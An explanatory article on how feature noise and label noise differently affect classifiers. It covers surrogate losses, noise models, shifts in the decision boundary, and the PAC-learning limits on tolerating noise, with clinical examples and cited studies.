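# Feature Noise and Label Noise in Classification: Why They Call for Different Loss Functions

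## What are feature noise and label noise?

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Training builds the rule from examples, each of which has features and a label. The features (older papers call them attributes) are measurements, such as a patient's blood values or the pixels of a photograph, and the label gives the class to which the patient or photograph belongs. Feature noise is error in the features of examples whose labels are correct. Label noise, which older papers call class noise or classification noise, is error in the labels of examples whose features are correct.

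Training minimises a loss, a formula that measures how poorly each prediction agrees with the label. Which properties does the loss need when the labels are wrong, which does it need when the features are wrong, and can one loss have both sets of properties?

### A test with one measurement

A clinic might test for a disease by measuring one marker in the blood, x. A patient's label y is +1 if she has the disease and −1 if she does not. The classifier turns the marker into a real-valued score f(x) and predicts disease when the score is positive. If f(x) = x − 7, the score is zero at x = 7. This point is the decision boundary, where the prediction changes. With two features and a linear score, the boundary would be a line. The model class is the set of rules that training can choose from, which here contains one rule for every possible cut-off.

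The margin, z = y f(x), is the label times the score. It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong, and its absolute value is the score's distance from zero. A sick patient with a marker of 9 has a score of 2 and a margin of 2.

Suppose the sensor is faulty and reads 5 instead of 9. Her score drops to −2, and so does her margin. If the sensor works but the diagnosis record wrongly lists her as healthy, her score stays at 2, her label becomes −1, and her margin is again −2. A loss that depends only on the margin is the same for both errors, although the first moved her score across the cut-off and the second changed only her label. A sensor error of four units shifts the margin by four units, whatever the patient's true score. A wrong label reverses the sign of the margin, so its effect is larger when the margin is larger. A very sick patient with a marker of 17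 who is recorded as healthy goes from a margin of 10 to a margin of −10.

Classifiers can be compared by their risk, which Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, define as the expected loss over the distribution that produces the examples. Their simplest loss is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when z ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise, so its risk is the probability of a wrong prediction. The Bayes classifier has the lowest such risk, but it can still make mistakes. If some healthy people and some sick people have a marker of exactly 7.5, no rule based on the marker classifies them all correctly. Since the true distribution is unknown, training minimises the average loss over the available examples.

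The clean risk is the expected loss on uncorrupted examples, and the noisy risk is the expected loss on corrupted ones. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) calls the noisy risk under the 0-1 loss a "disagreement rate". The term fits because a classifier that disagrees with a wrong label may well be right.

### The common losses

The 0-1 loss counts classification errors, which are usually what people care about, but it is hard to minimise in general because it jumps at a margin of zero and is flat everywhere else. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a function of the margin that is easier to minimise. The surrogate formulas below follow *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019). The three margins are for the sick patient at 9 with a correct record, a patient exactly on the boundary, and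 the sick patient at 17 recorded as "healthy".

| Loss | Formula | z = 2 | z = 0 | z = −10 | Grows without limit as z falls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if z ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 0 | 1 | 11 | Yes |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.13 | 0.69 | 10.00 | Yes |
| Squared | (1 − z)² | 1 | 1 | 121 | Yes |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^z) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 1.00 | No |
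| Ramp | max(0, min(1, (1 − z)/2)) | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | No |

(Conventions differ at z = 0, where Charoenphakdee and colleagues set the 0-1 loss to one half.)

Under the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, the last patient's one wrong record adds as much loss as eleven patients on the boundary. Under the squared loss, it adds as much as 121. Under the sigmoid and ramp losses, it adds about as much as two, and it would add hardly any more if her marker were 100. The squared loss also rises again for margins above 1, so a confidently correct prediction at z = 2 has the same loss as a prediction on the boundary.

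People still use the growing losses (hinge, logistic and squared) because they are convex, meaning that their curves only bend upwards. For a linear score, this guarantees that any minimum the training finds is the lowest one. The sigmoid and ramp losses lack that guarantee, but they are bounded, and their values at z and −z always add up to 1, a symmetry that matters when labels are wrong.

### How labels go wrong

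In symmetric label noise, the simplest model, every label flips with the same probability, whatever the patient's class or marker. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) defines it for k classes, with the wrong label equally likely to be any of the other k − 1. People's labeling errors are rarely this uniform, and the clearest real example is noise added on purpose. Advertisers who share data on which users bought something can flip some of these labels at random to protect the users' privacy. In the scheme that *Privacy Preserving Conversion Modeling in Data Clean Room* (2025) describes, each label stays the same with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), where ε is a "privacy budget" and a smaller budget means more protection. A budget of 1 flips about 27% of the labels, and a budget of 3 flips about 5%. *XMix* (2026) also connects privacy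 to symmetric noise, for more than two classes. Unusually for label noise, whoever adds it knows the rate exactly.

Class-conditional noise has a separate rate for each class. For example, Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records*, compared a Dublin maternity hospital's records of gestational diabetes with the diabetes team's list of laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. The records missed 564 of 3,952 cases, or 14.3%, and wrongly reported the disease in 771 of some 33,700 pregnancies without it, or 2.3%. The overall error rate was about 3.5%, but the rate for pregnancies with the disease was about six times the rate for those without it. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) mentions a similar case, in which crowdsourcing workers confuse image classes that look alike. For two classes, theorists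 usually require the rates to add up to less than 1, which, as Diochnos points out, allows one of them to exceed one half.

The Dublin figures are averages over each class, however, so some cases within a class may have been more likely to go unrecorded than others. If the chance of an error also varies with the patient's features, the noise is instance-dependent. Errors are expected to be more common near the decision boundary, where examples from different classes have similar features and human experts find them harder to tell apart. A patient with a marker of 7.1 is more likely to be misdiagnosed than one with a marker of 17. Medical images are the standard example. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays in which ambiguous radiology reports lead to wrong labels.

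Instance-dependent noise is so general that proving theorems about it requires some limit on the noise. One common limit, Massart noise, requires the flip probability at every input to stay below a fixed bound that is less than one half. Another, Tsybakov noise, allows flip probabilities arbitrarily close to one half, as long as the inputs where this happens are rare enough.

### How features go wrong

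A feature can be wrong in more ways than a yes-or-no label. In the most familiar model, additive noise, the recorded value is the true value plus a random error that averages zero and depends on neither the true value nor the label. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, a study of clinical prediction, give the example of a bathroom scale whose readings are slightly too high or too low each time. They also allow for systematic error. A glucose monitor from another manufacturer may shift every reading by a constant, and people who report their own weight may understate it more the heavier they are. The error can also depend on the label. Patients who already know that they are ill may recall their medical history better than healthy people do. The error in the feature then carries information about the class, which can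 make a classifier look better than it would with exact measurements.

Replacement noise discards the true value. SCI2S's *Noisy Data in Data Mining* describes an experimental scheme that, for each feature, replaces the values in a given percentage of examples with random values from that feature's range. The marker value of 9 is equally likely to become 2 or 16. Transcription errors and electronic faults can both cause this kind of noise. *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics* lists sudden false readings from communication dropouts and electromagnetic interference among the main faults of glucose sensors, along with Gaussian noise and slow drift.

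The natural way to model noise in a binary feature is to flip its value. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2020) studies features that flip independently of one another, either all at the same rate or each at its own. In practice, one clinic may define "has hypertension" by a blood pressure reading and another by the use of medication, so the same patient could be a yes at one and a no at the other. Such disagreements are not really random, and independent flips are an idealisation that researchers use because they can prove results about it.

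The last model, worst-case perturbation, doesn't use probabilities. It makes the most damaging change to the input within a given radius of its true value. With a radius of 1, a sick patient whose true value is 9 may get a reading of 8 and still be diagnosed correctly, but one at 7.5 may get a reading of 6.5 and be misdiagnosed. Such errors come from an attacker who wants a wrong answer. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tests medical image classifiers this way, with the change to each pixel capped at limits from 1/255 to 8/255 of the brightness scale, and separately tests them on blur, compression and random noise. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines robustness to corruptions as average performance over errors that don't depend on the classifier, and adversarial robustness as performance against the worst small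 change tailored to it.

### Where the noise occurs and what counts as success

What makes a good classifier also depends on whether the noise occurs in training, in use, or in both. The clinic might train its test on readings from a cheap sensor and later use an accurate one, so that only the training data is noisy. It might use the cheap sensor throughout, so that the same noise is present in training and use. Or it might train on careful laboratory measurements and then send the test home with patients, so that only the readings in use are noisy.

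In the first problem, the goal is to recover the rule that holds for the true marker. Cheraghchi and colleagues have this goal in mind when they speak of data-driven science, where one wants to know how the world works despite recording errors. The second problem is only to build a device that works on a given sensor's readings, which does not require recovering that rule. One can treat the readings as the features and look for the Bayes classifier of the noisy distribution. Some sick and healthy patients with different markers now have the same reading, so the label looks partly random given the reading. Cheraghchi and colleagues note that a suitable label-noise model may describe this situation. The lowest achievable error may be higher than with exact features. In the third problem, the training data are fine, and the difficulty is to prepare for errors that they do not contain.

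Luijken and colleagues simulated versions of all three with logistic regression on a single feature, using 2,000 patients for training and 2,000 for testing. They measured the c-statistic, which is how well the scores rank sick patients above healthy ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), and the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predicted probabilities are neither too extreme nor too moderate. All the measurements contained some random error, so the simulations compared more noise with less. With equal noise in training and testing, the c-statistic was 0.70 in both and the slope was 1. When the test measurements were noisier, the c-statistic fell from 0.745 in training to 0.655 in testing, and the slope fell to 0.38, which means the predictions were far too extreme. When the training measurements were noisier, the c-statistic rose from 0.655 to 0.745, but the slope rose to 3.1, which means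 the predictions were far too moderate. With one feature, every positive coefficient ranks the patients in the same order, so the ranking depended only on the noise at the time of use, while the noise in training affected the size of the scores.

The third problem also arises with real devices. Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, trained a model on ordinary glucose-monitor readings to predict dangerously low blood sugar within the next hour. They then added Gaussian noise to the test readings and kept the true outcomes. Noise of only 5% of the reading hurt performance significantly. The model raised too many alarms because random jitter between readings resembled the sharp falls in glucose that it had learned to treat as warnings. The training readings were also somewhat noisy, since the original monitor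 was an early model with a fairly high error rate.

Label noise does not divide up in this way, because a classifier in use receives no label. It receives a patient's marker reading, for example, and predicts the diagnosis. Wrong labels can do harm in training or distort the test of how good the classifier is, but they are not an input to its predictions. The usual standard is therefore accuracy on clean labels. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry call a loss noise-tolerant if minimising it on noisy data gives a classifier that is as accurate on clean data as one trained on clean data. The SCI2S protocol also keeps the test data clean in experiments on label noise, but allows either clean or noisy test data in experiments on feature noise.

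In the Dublin study, models trained on the faulty records and on validated ones did equally well against validated labels, with an average precision (the share of alarms that are correct, summarized across thresholds) of 0.451 and 0.450. When Germaine and colleagues scored the same model trained on validated records against the faulty records instead, its average precision dropped to 0.395. These results don't establish that label noise in training is harmless, even at these modest rates, because the validated set left out every pregnancy on which the two databases disagreed, and those may have been the hardest to classify.

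Some theorems on instance-dependent noise are exceptions to the clean standard because they bound the error against the noisy labels. Diochnos distinguishes such a guarantee from one about the true classes. For features, the choice of standard depends on which sensor the clinic will have. *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems* (Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson, 2023) shows that corrupting labels amounts to changing only the loss, while corrupting features also changes the model class.

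## How does each kind of noise move the decision boundary?

To see how each kind of noise moves the decision boundary, suppose the clinic has unlimited patient data and can choose any rule, so that neither sample size nor the choice of loss matters.

Let η(x), the class probability, be the share of patients with marker x who have the disease. The Bayes classifier predicts disease where η(x) is above one half, so its boundary is where η(x) crosses one half. In noisy data, the share of patients at x labeled "sick" is a different number, η̃(x). A learner with unlimited noisy data puts the boundary where η̃(x) crosses one half, which may not be the same place.

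### Label noise with fixed rates

Let a be the probability that a sick patient's label flips, and b the probability that a healthy patient's label flips. Of the patients with marker x, a share η(x) is sick, and a fraction 1 − a of them keep the "sick" label. The remaining share, 1 − η(x), is healthy, and a fraction b of them get a "sick" label by mistake. Together, these two groups give

η̃(x) = (1 − a) η(x) + b (1 − η(x)) = (1 − a − b) η(x) + b.

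The noisy probability at x depends only on the true probability at the same x.

In symmetric noise, both rates equal some r, and subtracting one half from each side gives

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2r)(η(x) − 1/2).

If r is below one half, the factor 1 − 2r is positive, so η̃(x) is above one half exactly where η(x) is. The noise flattens the curve without moving the boundary. For example, if every patient in a group is sick and r = 0.3, about 70% of them are labeled "sick", which is still a majority.

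Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) point out in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that only the crossing at one half is protected in this way. Suppose the clinic considers a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm, so it predicts disease whenever the probability is above 0.2. With 30% symmetric noise, η̃(x) is never below 0.3, so applying the same cut-off to the noisy probability would classify every patient as sick. The correct cut-off on the noisy probability is 0.38, and finding it requires knowing the noise rate.

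When a and b differ, even the crossing at one half moves. Solving the formula for the point where η̃(x) exceeds one half gives

η(x) > (1/2 − b) / (1 − a − b).

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) builds one of its methods on the observation that the best rule for the noisy labels is still a threshold on η(x), but at the wrong value. If sick patients' labels flip more often than healthy patients' labels, the threshold is above one half and the rule predicts disease too rarely. The error rates in the Dublin diabetes records (14.3% for sick patients and 2.3% for healthy ones) would put the threshold at 0.57 if errors were equally likely for all patients within a class. If more than half of sick patients' labels flip, the threshold is above 1 and the best rule for the noisy labels never predicts disease.

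Suppose the marker is rescaled to follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in both groups, with mean 1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones. If the two groups are equally common, η(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), and the boundary is at 0. If 30% of the sick patients' labels then flip and none of the others do, the threshold on η(x) rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, which moves the boundary to about 0.46. The error on clean labels rises from 15.9% to 18.3%. The new rule misses 29% of sick patients instead of 16%, and raises false alarms for 7% of healthy ones instead of 16%.

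The boundary moves less when η(x) rises more steeply. If the means were 3 and −3, the same noise would move the boundary only to 0.15, and the error would rise from 0.135% to 0.151%. If the marker separated the classes perfectly, η(x) would jump from 0 to 1, and every threshold between those values would give the same predictions.

These results describe the best rule, but not every method finds it. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the majority label among the k most similar training examples, finds the best rule for the labels it receives if k grows suitably with the data. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) shows that it therefore reaches the lowest possible clean error under symmetric noise at any rate below one half. Because it learns the best rule for the noisy labels, it can go wrong under class-conditional noise,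 and *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* notes that the ordinary version loses this guarantee there.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) can misplace the boundary even under symmetric noise. It fits a normal distribution to each labelled group, with the same spread for both, and derives the boundary from the fit. Cannings and colleagues consider a case with the two distributions above, plus an uninformative second feature, where only one example in ten is positive. The best boundary is at 1.10, with an error of 7.0%. After 30% of all labels flip, their formula puts LDA's boundary at 2.02 and its error at 8.6%, even with unlimited data. The boundary moves because each labelled group is now a mixture of both classes, which a single normal distribution does not fit. When the classes are equally common, the distortions cancel and the boundary does not move.

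### Feature noise

Now let the labels be correct and the sensor faulty. Patients with a reading of u have various true markers, and the share of them who are sick is an average over those markers:

η̃(u) = ∫ η(x) p(x | u) dx,

where p(x | u) is the probability density of the true marker x among patients with reading u. For example, suppose that among patients with a reading of 8, a quarter have a true marker of 6, half have 8 and a quarter have 10. If 10%, 70% and 98% of patients with these true markers are sick, then 62% of the patients with a reading of 8 are sick. The formula assumes that the sensor's error does not depend on the diagnosis once the true marker is fixed.

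*Minimax fast rates for discriminant analysis with errors in variables* (Loustau and Marteau, 2015) describes the same effect through the density of each class. When noise is additive, the density of the readings is the true density convolved with the density of the noise, so every point of the original curve spreads out into the shape of the noise. Peaks become lower and wider, and classes that were apart begin to overlap.

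Feature noise and symmetric label noise both flatten the class probability η(x), but symmetric label noise pulls it towards one half, while feature noise pulls it towards the overall share of sick patients, because a reading from a useless sensor gives no information beyond how common the disease is. If half of the patients are sick, these two values are the same, and in the one-marker example with means 1 and −1 the boundary stays at 0 however noisy the sensor is. If only one patient in ten is sick, a sensor error with variance 1 moves the boundary from 1.10 to 2.20, because a noisier reading must be more extreme to outweigh the rarity of the disease.

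Moving the boundary from 1.10 to 2.20 is the right response to a noisy sensor because it lowers the error on noisy readings from 11.5% to 9.1%. The original boundary does worse on these readings than classifying everyone as healthy. On accurate readings, the same move raises the error from 7.0% to 8.9%.

With two features, noise can also rotate the boundary. Suppose the classes are equally common, sick patients average (1, 1) and healthy ones (−1, −1), and the features are independent within each class, each with variance 1. The best rule adds the features with equal weights, (1, 1). Adding noise with variance 3 to the second feature alone raises its variance to 4. For normal distributions with the same covariance matrix, the best weights are the inverse of that matrix times the difference between the class means. When the features are independent, this means dividing each feature's difference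 in means by its variance, so the best weights become proportional to (1, 0.25).

| Weights | Error on accurate inputs | Error on noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 7.9% | 18.6% |
| (1, 0.25) | 11.3% | 13.2% |

A clinic that will keep using the noisy sensor should want the tilted rule, which still makes some use of the bad feature. Ignoring that feature would give an error of 15.9%. A clinic that plans to buy a better sensor should instead want the best rule for accurate inputs. To recover that rule, Loustau and Marteau first undo the blur mathematically, which requires knowing the distribution of the noise.

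Label noise with fixed rates changes only the threshold on η(x), so the new boundary is another contour of the same function. In this example the contours are parallel lines, so label noise can shift the boundary but not rotate it. Feature noise can rotate it because it averages η over different inputs, and the result can have contours in new directions. If both features had the same amount of noise, however, the weights would stay equal, so the boundary would not rotate and only the error on noisy inputs would rise.

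### The same rate of each

*Attribute noise robust binary classification* (Petety, Tripathi and Hemachandra, 2019) gives an example in which the two kinds of noise can be compared at the same rate. The only feature, x, is either −1 or 1. A quarter of the population has x = −1 and the label +1, and the other three quarters have x = 1 and the label −1, so the rule "predict the opposite of x" is always right.

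| Noise | Share labelled +1 at a recorded x of −1 | Share labelled +1 at a recorded x of 1 | Best rule for the noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | Opposite of x |
| 40% of labels flip | 60% | 40% | Opposite of x |
| 40% of features flip | 33% | 18% | Always −1 |

When labels flip, each group keeps a majority of correct labels. Feature flips move 40% of the large group, or 30% of the population, to x = −1. The small group's remaining members there make up only 15% of the population, so the large group outnumbers them two to one, and the best rule for the noisy data predicts −1 everywhere. That rule is wrong for a quarter of the population on clean data, but it is still better for noisy inputs, where the original rule would be wrong 40% of the time.

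The rule changes as soon as the feature's flip rate exceeds 25%. If the groups were the same size, it would not change at any rate below one half, and flipping the feature would have the same effect as flipping the label. The difference in the table comes entirely from the unequal class sizes. (Petety and colleagues also show that the squared loss can avoid this failure in linear rules without an offset.)

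### Label noise that depends on the input

The comparison so far favours label noise only because its flip rates were fixed. If the flip probabilities vary with the marker, the same formula holds at each point, with a(x) and b(x) in place of a and b. Menon and colleagues consider the case in which sick and healthy patients with the same marker have the same flip probability, r(x), always below one half. The factor 1 − 2r(x) then varies with x but stays positive, so the boundary does not move, even if errors are most frequent near it.

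The boundary can move when flips at the same marker mostly go in one direction. Cannings and colleagues give the exact condition, for noise with a(x) + b(x) below 1. Where η(x) is above one half, the best prediction survives only if

a(x) − b(x) < (2η(x) − 1)(1 − a(x) − b(x)).

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as η(x) approaches one half, so a small imbalance between the flip rates is enough to change the prediction there. If only sick patients' labels flip, for example, the flip rate has to reach 47% to change the prediction where 95% of patients are sick, but only 9% where 55% are sick.

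The boundary can therefore move even when few labels are wrong. In the clinic with a cut-off at 7, suppose that everyone above the cut-off is sick and that 4% of all patients have markers between 7 and 8. If doctors record 60% of these patients as healthy, only 2.4% of all labels are wrong. But most patients between 7 and 8 now have a "healthy" label, so the best rule for the noisy data moves the cut-off to 8 and misses all of them. Symmetric noise at a rate of 40% would have left the cut-off at 7.

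The damage still has a limit. For any rule, the error measured against noisy labels differs from the error against true labels by at most the share of labels that are wrong. The noise can make the best rule look worse by up to that share and another rule look better by up to the same share. The rule with the lowest error on noisy labels can therefore exceed the best rule's error on true labels by at most twice that share. With 2.4% of labels wrong, the limit is 4.8%, close to the clinic's 4%. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that without further assumptions, some error proportional to the average noise rate is unavoidable.

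More data does not help, because the more common noisy label at the affected markers is the wrong one. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, formalize this with relative signal strength, which for two classes is the ratio of η̃(x) − 1/2 to η(x) − 1/2, or zero if the ratio is negative. It equals 1 − 2r everywhere under symmetric noise and is zero wherever the clean and noisy rules disagree. If it may be zero for a share ε of the population, no method trained only on noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below ε/2 for two classes, even with unlimited data.

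Noise that depends on the input can also help. Cannings and colleagues imagine a doctor who is more likely to misdiagnose a tumour the more it looks like the other kind. At a point where 60% of tumours are malignant, she might mislabel 30% of the benign ones and 10% of the malignant ones. She then labels 66% as malignant, so the majority is larger among the noisy labels than among the true ones. If her errors follow the same pattern on the other side of the boundary, the boundary stays in place and the probability of a malignant label changes more steeply across it. Cannings and colleagues prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier can then learn faster from the doctor's labels than from the true ones.

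### Experiments on where the flips occur

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Kucer and colleagues, 2022) tests how much the location of wrong labels matters, starting with noise that does not depend on the input. Suppose that a fraction ε of each class gets wrong labels, spread evenly over s other classes. At an input whose true class is certain, the correct label has probability 1 − ε and each of the s wrong labels has probability ε/s. The correct label is the most common one as long as ε is below s/(s + 1), which the paper calls the tipping point. The tipping point is 90% for uniform noise over ten classes (s = 9), 99.9% for uniform noise over a thousand classes, and 50% if all the errors in a class go to one other class. These figures apply to inputs that clearly belong to one class. Where classes overlap, uneven noise can move the boundary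 well below the tipping point, as it did in the example with 30% of positives flipped.

They then made the label flips depend on the input. In GapMin, the examples most likely to get a wrong label are those near a boundary, while in GapMax they are those farthest from any boundary. In both schemes, the wrong label is the most plausible alternative class. They trained a small neural network on artificial data with two features and up to ten classes, using 100 training examples per class. GapMax was the most harmful scheme and significantly lowered accuracy on clean labels at noise rates of only 10% and 20%.

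Errors far from the boundary do more harm than errors near it because the two kinds of noise flip different labels. Distance itself doesn't matter with two classes and unlimited data, since a well-placed flip adds two errors wherever it occurs. Where 95% of patients are sick, changing the prediction requires flipping the labels of 45% of the patients and adds errors for 90%. Where 55% are sick, the figures are 5% and 10%. Under GapMin's formula, a label is most likely to flip when it disagrees with what the features suggest, so many of the flips support the correct prediction, as the doctor's errors do. GapMax flips the labels that agree best with the features, and once it has flipped most of those in a region, it creates a new boundary there.

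Oyen and colleagues also trained an image classifier, ResNet-32, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 small photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. They compared class-conditional noise with a version of GapMax that used the visual similarity of images in place of the unknown class probabilities. Their tables call the second kind "feature noise", although it changes only the labels, not the images. The table below gives the percentage of clean test labels that the network predicted correctly when trained without any special treatment for noise. Each pair of numbers gives the class-conditional result first.

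| Data and number of wrong classes (s) | 20% of labels wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, s = 1 | 78.2 / 76.9 | 58.9 / 59.9 | 35.3 / 35.9 |
| CIFAR-10, s = 5 | 80.8 / 78.7 | 66.9 / 63.7 | 48.7 / 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100, s = 1 | 57.4 / 53.8 | 42.2 / 37.2 | 24.3 / 20.4 |
| CIFAR-100, s = 5 | 57.5 / 54.6 | 47.8 / 39.3 | 34.2 / 22.7 |

Input-dependent noise was worse in ten of the twelve comparisons, by 1 to 11 percentage points. This effect was smaller than that of the noise rate itself, and it nearly vanished with s = 1 on CIFAR-10. Visual similarity is only a rough guide to the true class probabilities, so these flips were probably milder than the worst case in the theory.

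The network's accuracy also fell steadily, with no sudden drop at the tipping point. One likely reason is that a large network trained on limited data can memorise individual wrong labels, which lowers accuracy even where most labels are right. The tipping point is easier to see with CleanLab, a method that removes examples with suspicious labels before training. On CIFAR-10 with class-conditional noise and s = 1, where the tipping point is 50%, its accuracy fell from 83.4% to 21.7% as the noise rose from 40% to 60%. With s = 5, where the tipping point is 83%, the same rise in noise lowered its accuracy only from 86.7% to 81.7%.

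### When annotators see the corrupted input

Feature noise can cause label noise that depends on the input. Ghosh and colleagues mention measurement errors as one source of wrong labels. Oyen and colleagues expect labelling mistakes when an image is blurry or a cancer patient's biomarkers conflict. Loustau and Marteau give the example of medical scans, where both the imaging process and the practitioner's interpretation add noise.

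Suppose that a patient in the clinic is sick exactly when her true marker is above 7. The doctor sees a reading with a random error of variance 1 and diagnoses disease when the reading is above 7. A laboratory later measures the true marker, and the training data pair the laboratory's value with the doctor's diagnosis, so the features are now correct and the labels are noisy. The chance of a wrong label is 46% for a patient with a true marker of 7.1, 16% at 8, and 2% at 9. This chance approaches one half at the boundary but never exceeds it, so with unlimited data the boundary stays at 7.

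If the doctor's sensor also reads one unit too low on average, a patient at 7.1 gets the wrong label 82% of the time, and the error rate falls to one half only at a marker value of 8. The constant error in the feature causes one-sided errors in the labels, concentrated where they can move the boundary. The boundary in the training data therefore moves to 8, as it did when doctors missed most of the patients between 7 and 8.

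The problem is harder to notice if the data contain the doctor's own readings instead of the laboratory's values. Every patient with a reading above 7 is then labeled "sick" and every other patient "healthy", so the data look free of noise and a cut-off at 7 makes no errors on them. The formula for feature noise does not apply here because it assumes that the label does not depend on the sensor's error, whereas the same error has affected both the reading and the label. This cut-off would also look correct on test data from the same clinic, although it misses most patients with true markers between 7 and 8.

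## How much noise of each kind can any learner tolerate?

The best rule for noisy data can be wrong for clean data, but a better method might still learn the right rule for clean data from noisy examples. Learning theorists have studied when this is possible at all, whatever loss the method minimises.

The usual framework for this question is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A fixed but unknown rule, the target, gives every input its true label, so the classes don't overlap. The learner knows a model class that contains the target and receives random examples from an unknown distribution. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a rule whose error on clean examples is below ε. It must do this for every target in the class and every distribution, with an amount of data that grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of features. Angluin and Laird (1988),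 in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by sight. If she has to be right 80% of the time, and her employers want to be 98% sure that one training period is enough, then ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.02.

### Label noise costs data

Without noise, a learner with N rules to choose from can take (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples and pick any rule that agrees with all of them. But a single wrong label can eliminate every rule, including the target. Angluin and Laird's learner instead picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, and so minimises the 0-1 loss.

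Let r be the rate of symmetric label noise and d a rule's error on clean data. The rule disagrees with a noisy label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability d(1 − r), or when the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − d)r. The total is

r + (1 − 2r)d.

If noise flips a share r of the labels at random, a rule with true error d disagrees on average with a share r + (1 − 2r)d of the noisy labels. When r is below one half, this share rises with d, so the noise preserves the ranking of the rules. The target disagrees with a share r of the labels, and any rule with an error of at least ε disagrees with at least r + (1 − 2r)ε. Diochnos points out that the ranking survives even if the model class does not contain the target.

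The learner needs enough examples to measure every rule's disagreement rate to within half of the gap, (1 − 2r)ε. A standard bound on sampling error shows that this many are enough:

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2r)²).

Halving the error of an estimated proportion takes four times as many examples, which is why the gap enters as a square. At r = 0.4 the gap is a fifth of its noise-free width, so the bound is 25 times as high. With ten yes-or-no features, for example, there are 1,024 rules of the form "sick if all of these features are present". For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2,100 examples when noise is negligible, 5,900 at a rate of 20%, 53,000 at 40% and 5.3 million at 49%. (Laird found a sharper bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².)

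The learner doesn't need to know the noise rate r in advance. The target rule disagrees with a share r of the labels, and no rule has a lower expected disagreement rate, so the lowest rate observed in a large sample estimates r. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries an upper limit of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, with a larger sample each time, and stops when the lowest observed rate is clearly below the limit.

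The guarantee depends on the noise being uniform. If the errors are concentrated in one group of inputs, a wrong rule can agree with more labels than the target does, as happened when doctors missed most of the patients with markers between 7 and 8.

### Finding the rule in reasonable time

Fifty features give 2^50 rules of this kind, called conjunctions, which is too many to check one by one. Angluin and Laird prove that finding the conjunction with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard. A fast method would also solve the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. But their proof uses specially constructed samples, and they show that a learner can avoid the problem when the noise is random.

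The simplest method for noise-free data starts by requiring every feature and drops any that is absent in a sick patient. With noise, one healthy patient mislabeled "sick" can remove a feature that belongs in the rule, as the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains. It is safer to count how many of the patients without a feature are labeled "sick". If the disease requires a fever, all patients without one are healthy, so the share labeled "sick" is the noise rate, r. If the disease doesn't require a fever and 20% of the patients without one are sick, the share is r + (1 − 2r) × 0.2. At a noise rate of 30%, the learner has to distinguish 30% from 38%, which takes a moderate number of patients and one count per feature. Features that are almost never absent can stay in the rule, since they hardly affect its predictions. Angluin and Laird's efficient algorithm works this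 way, and also covers conjunctions of short "or" clauses.

Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, turned this idea into a general method. In his statistical-query model, the learner receives estimates of the probabilities of events it chooses, such as a patient having no fever and being sick, instead of individual examples. Each estimate is accurate to within a chosen tolerance. Kearns proves that if a learner can find the target efficiently from these estimates, it can also do so from examples with symmetric label noise at any rate r below one half. The proof recovers each clean answer from noisy data. Among the inputs for which the label decides whether the event occurs, noise changes a clean probability q to r + (1 − 2r)q, so subtracting r and dividing by 1 − 2r recovers q. The same inversion can be built into a loss when the noise rates are known.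 For other inputs, label noise doesn't affect whether the event occurs.

Nearly every class that theorists knew how to learn efficiently without noise turned out to be learnable from statistical queries. The main exception is parity rules, where the label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain features is odd or even. Kearns proves that no algorithm can learn them efficiently from statistical queries. Learning them efficiently from noisy labels is still an open problem, and Diochnos notes that several cryptographic schemes rely on this problem being hard. The obstacle is computing time, since the sample bound applies to parities too. With 50 features, 40% of labels wrong, and the same ε and δ as before, about 190,000 examples contain enough information to find the right parity.

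### Feature noise can hide the rule

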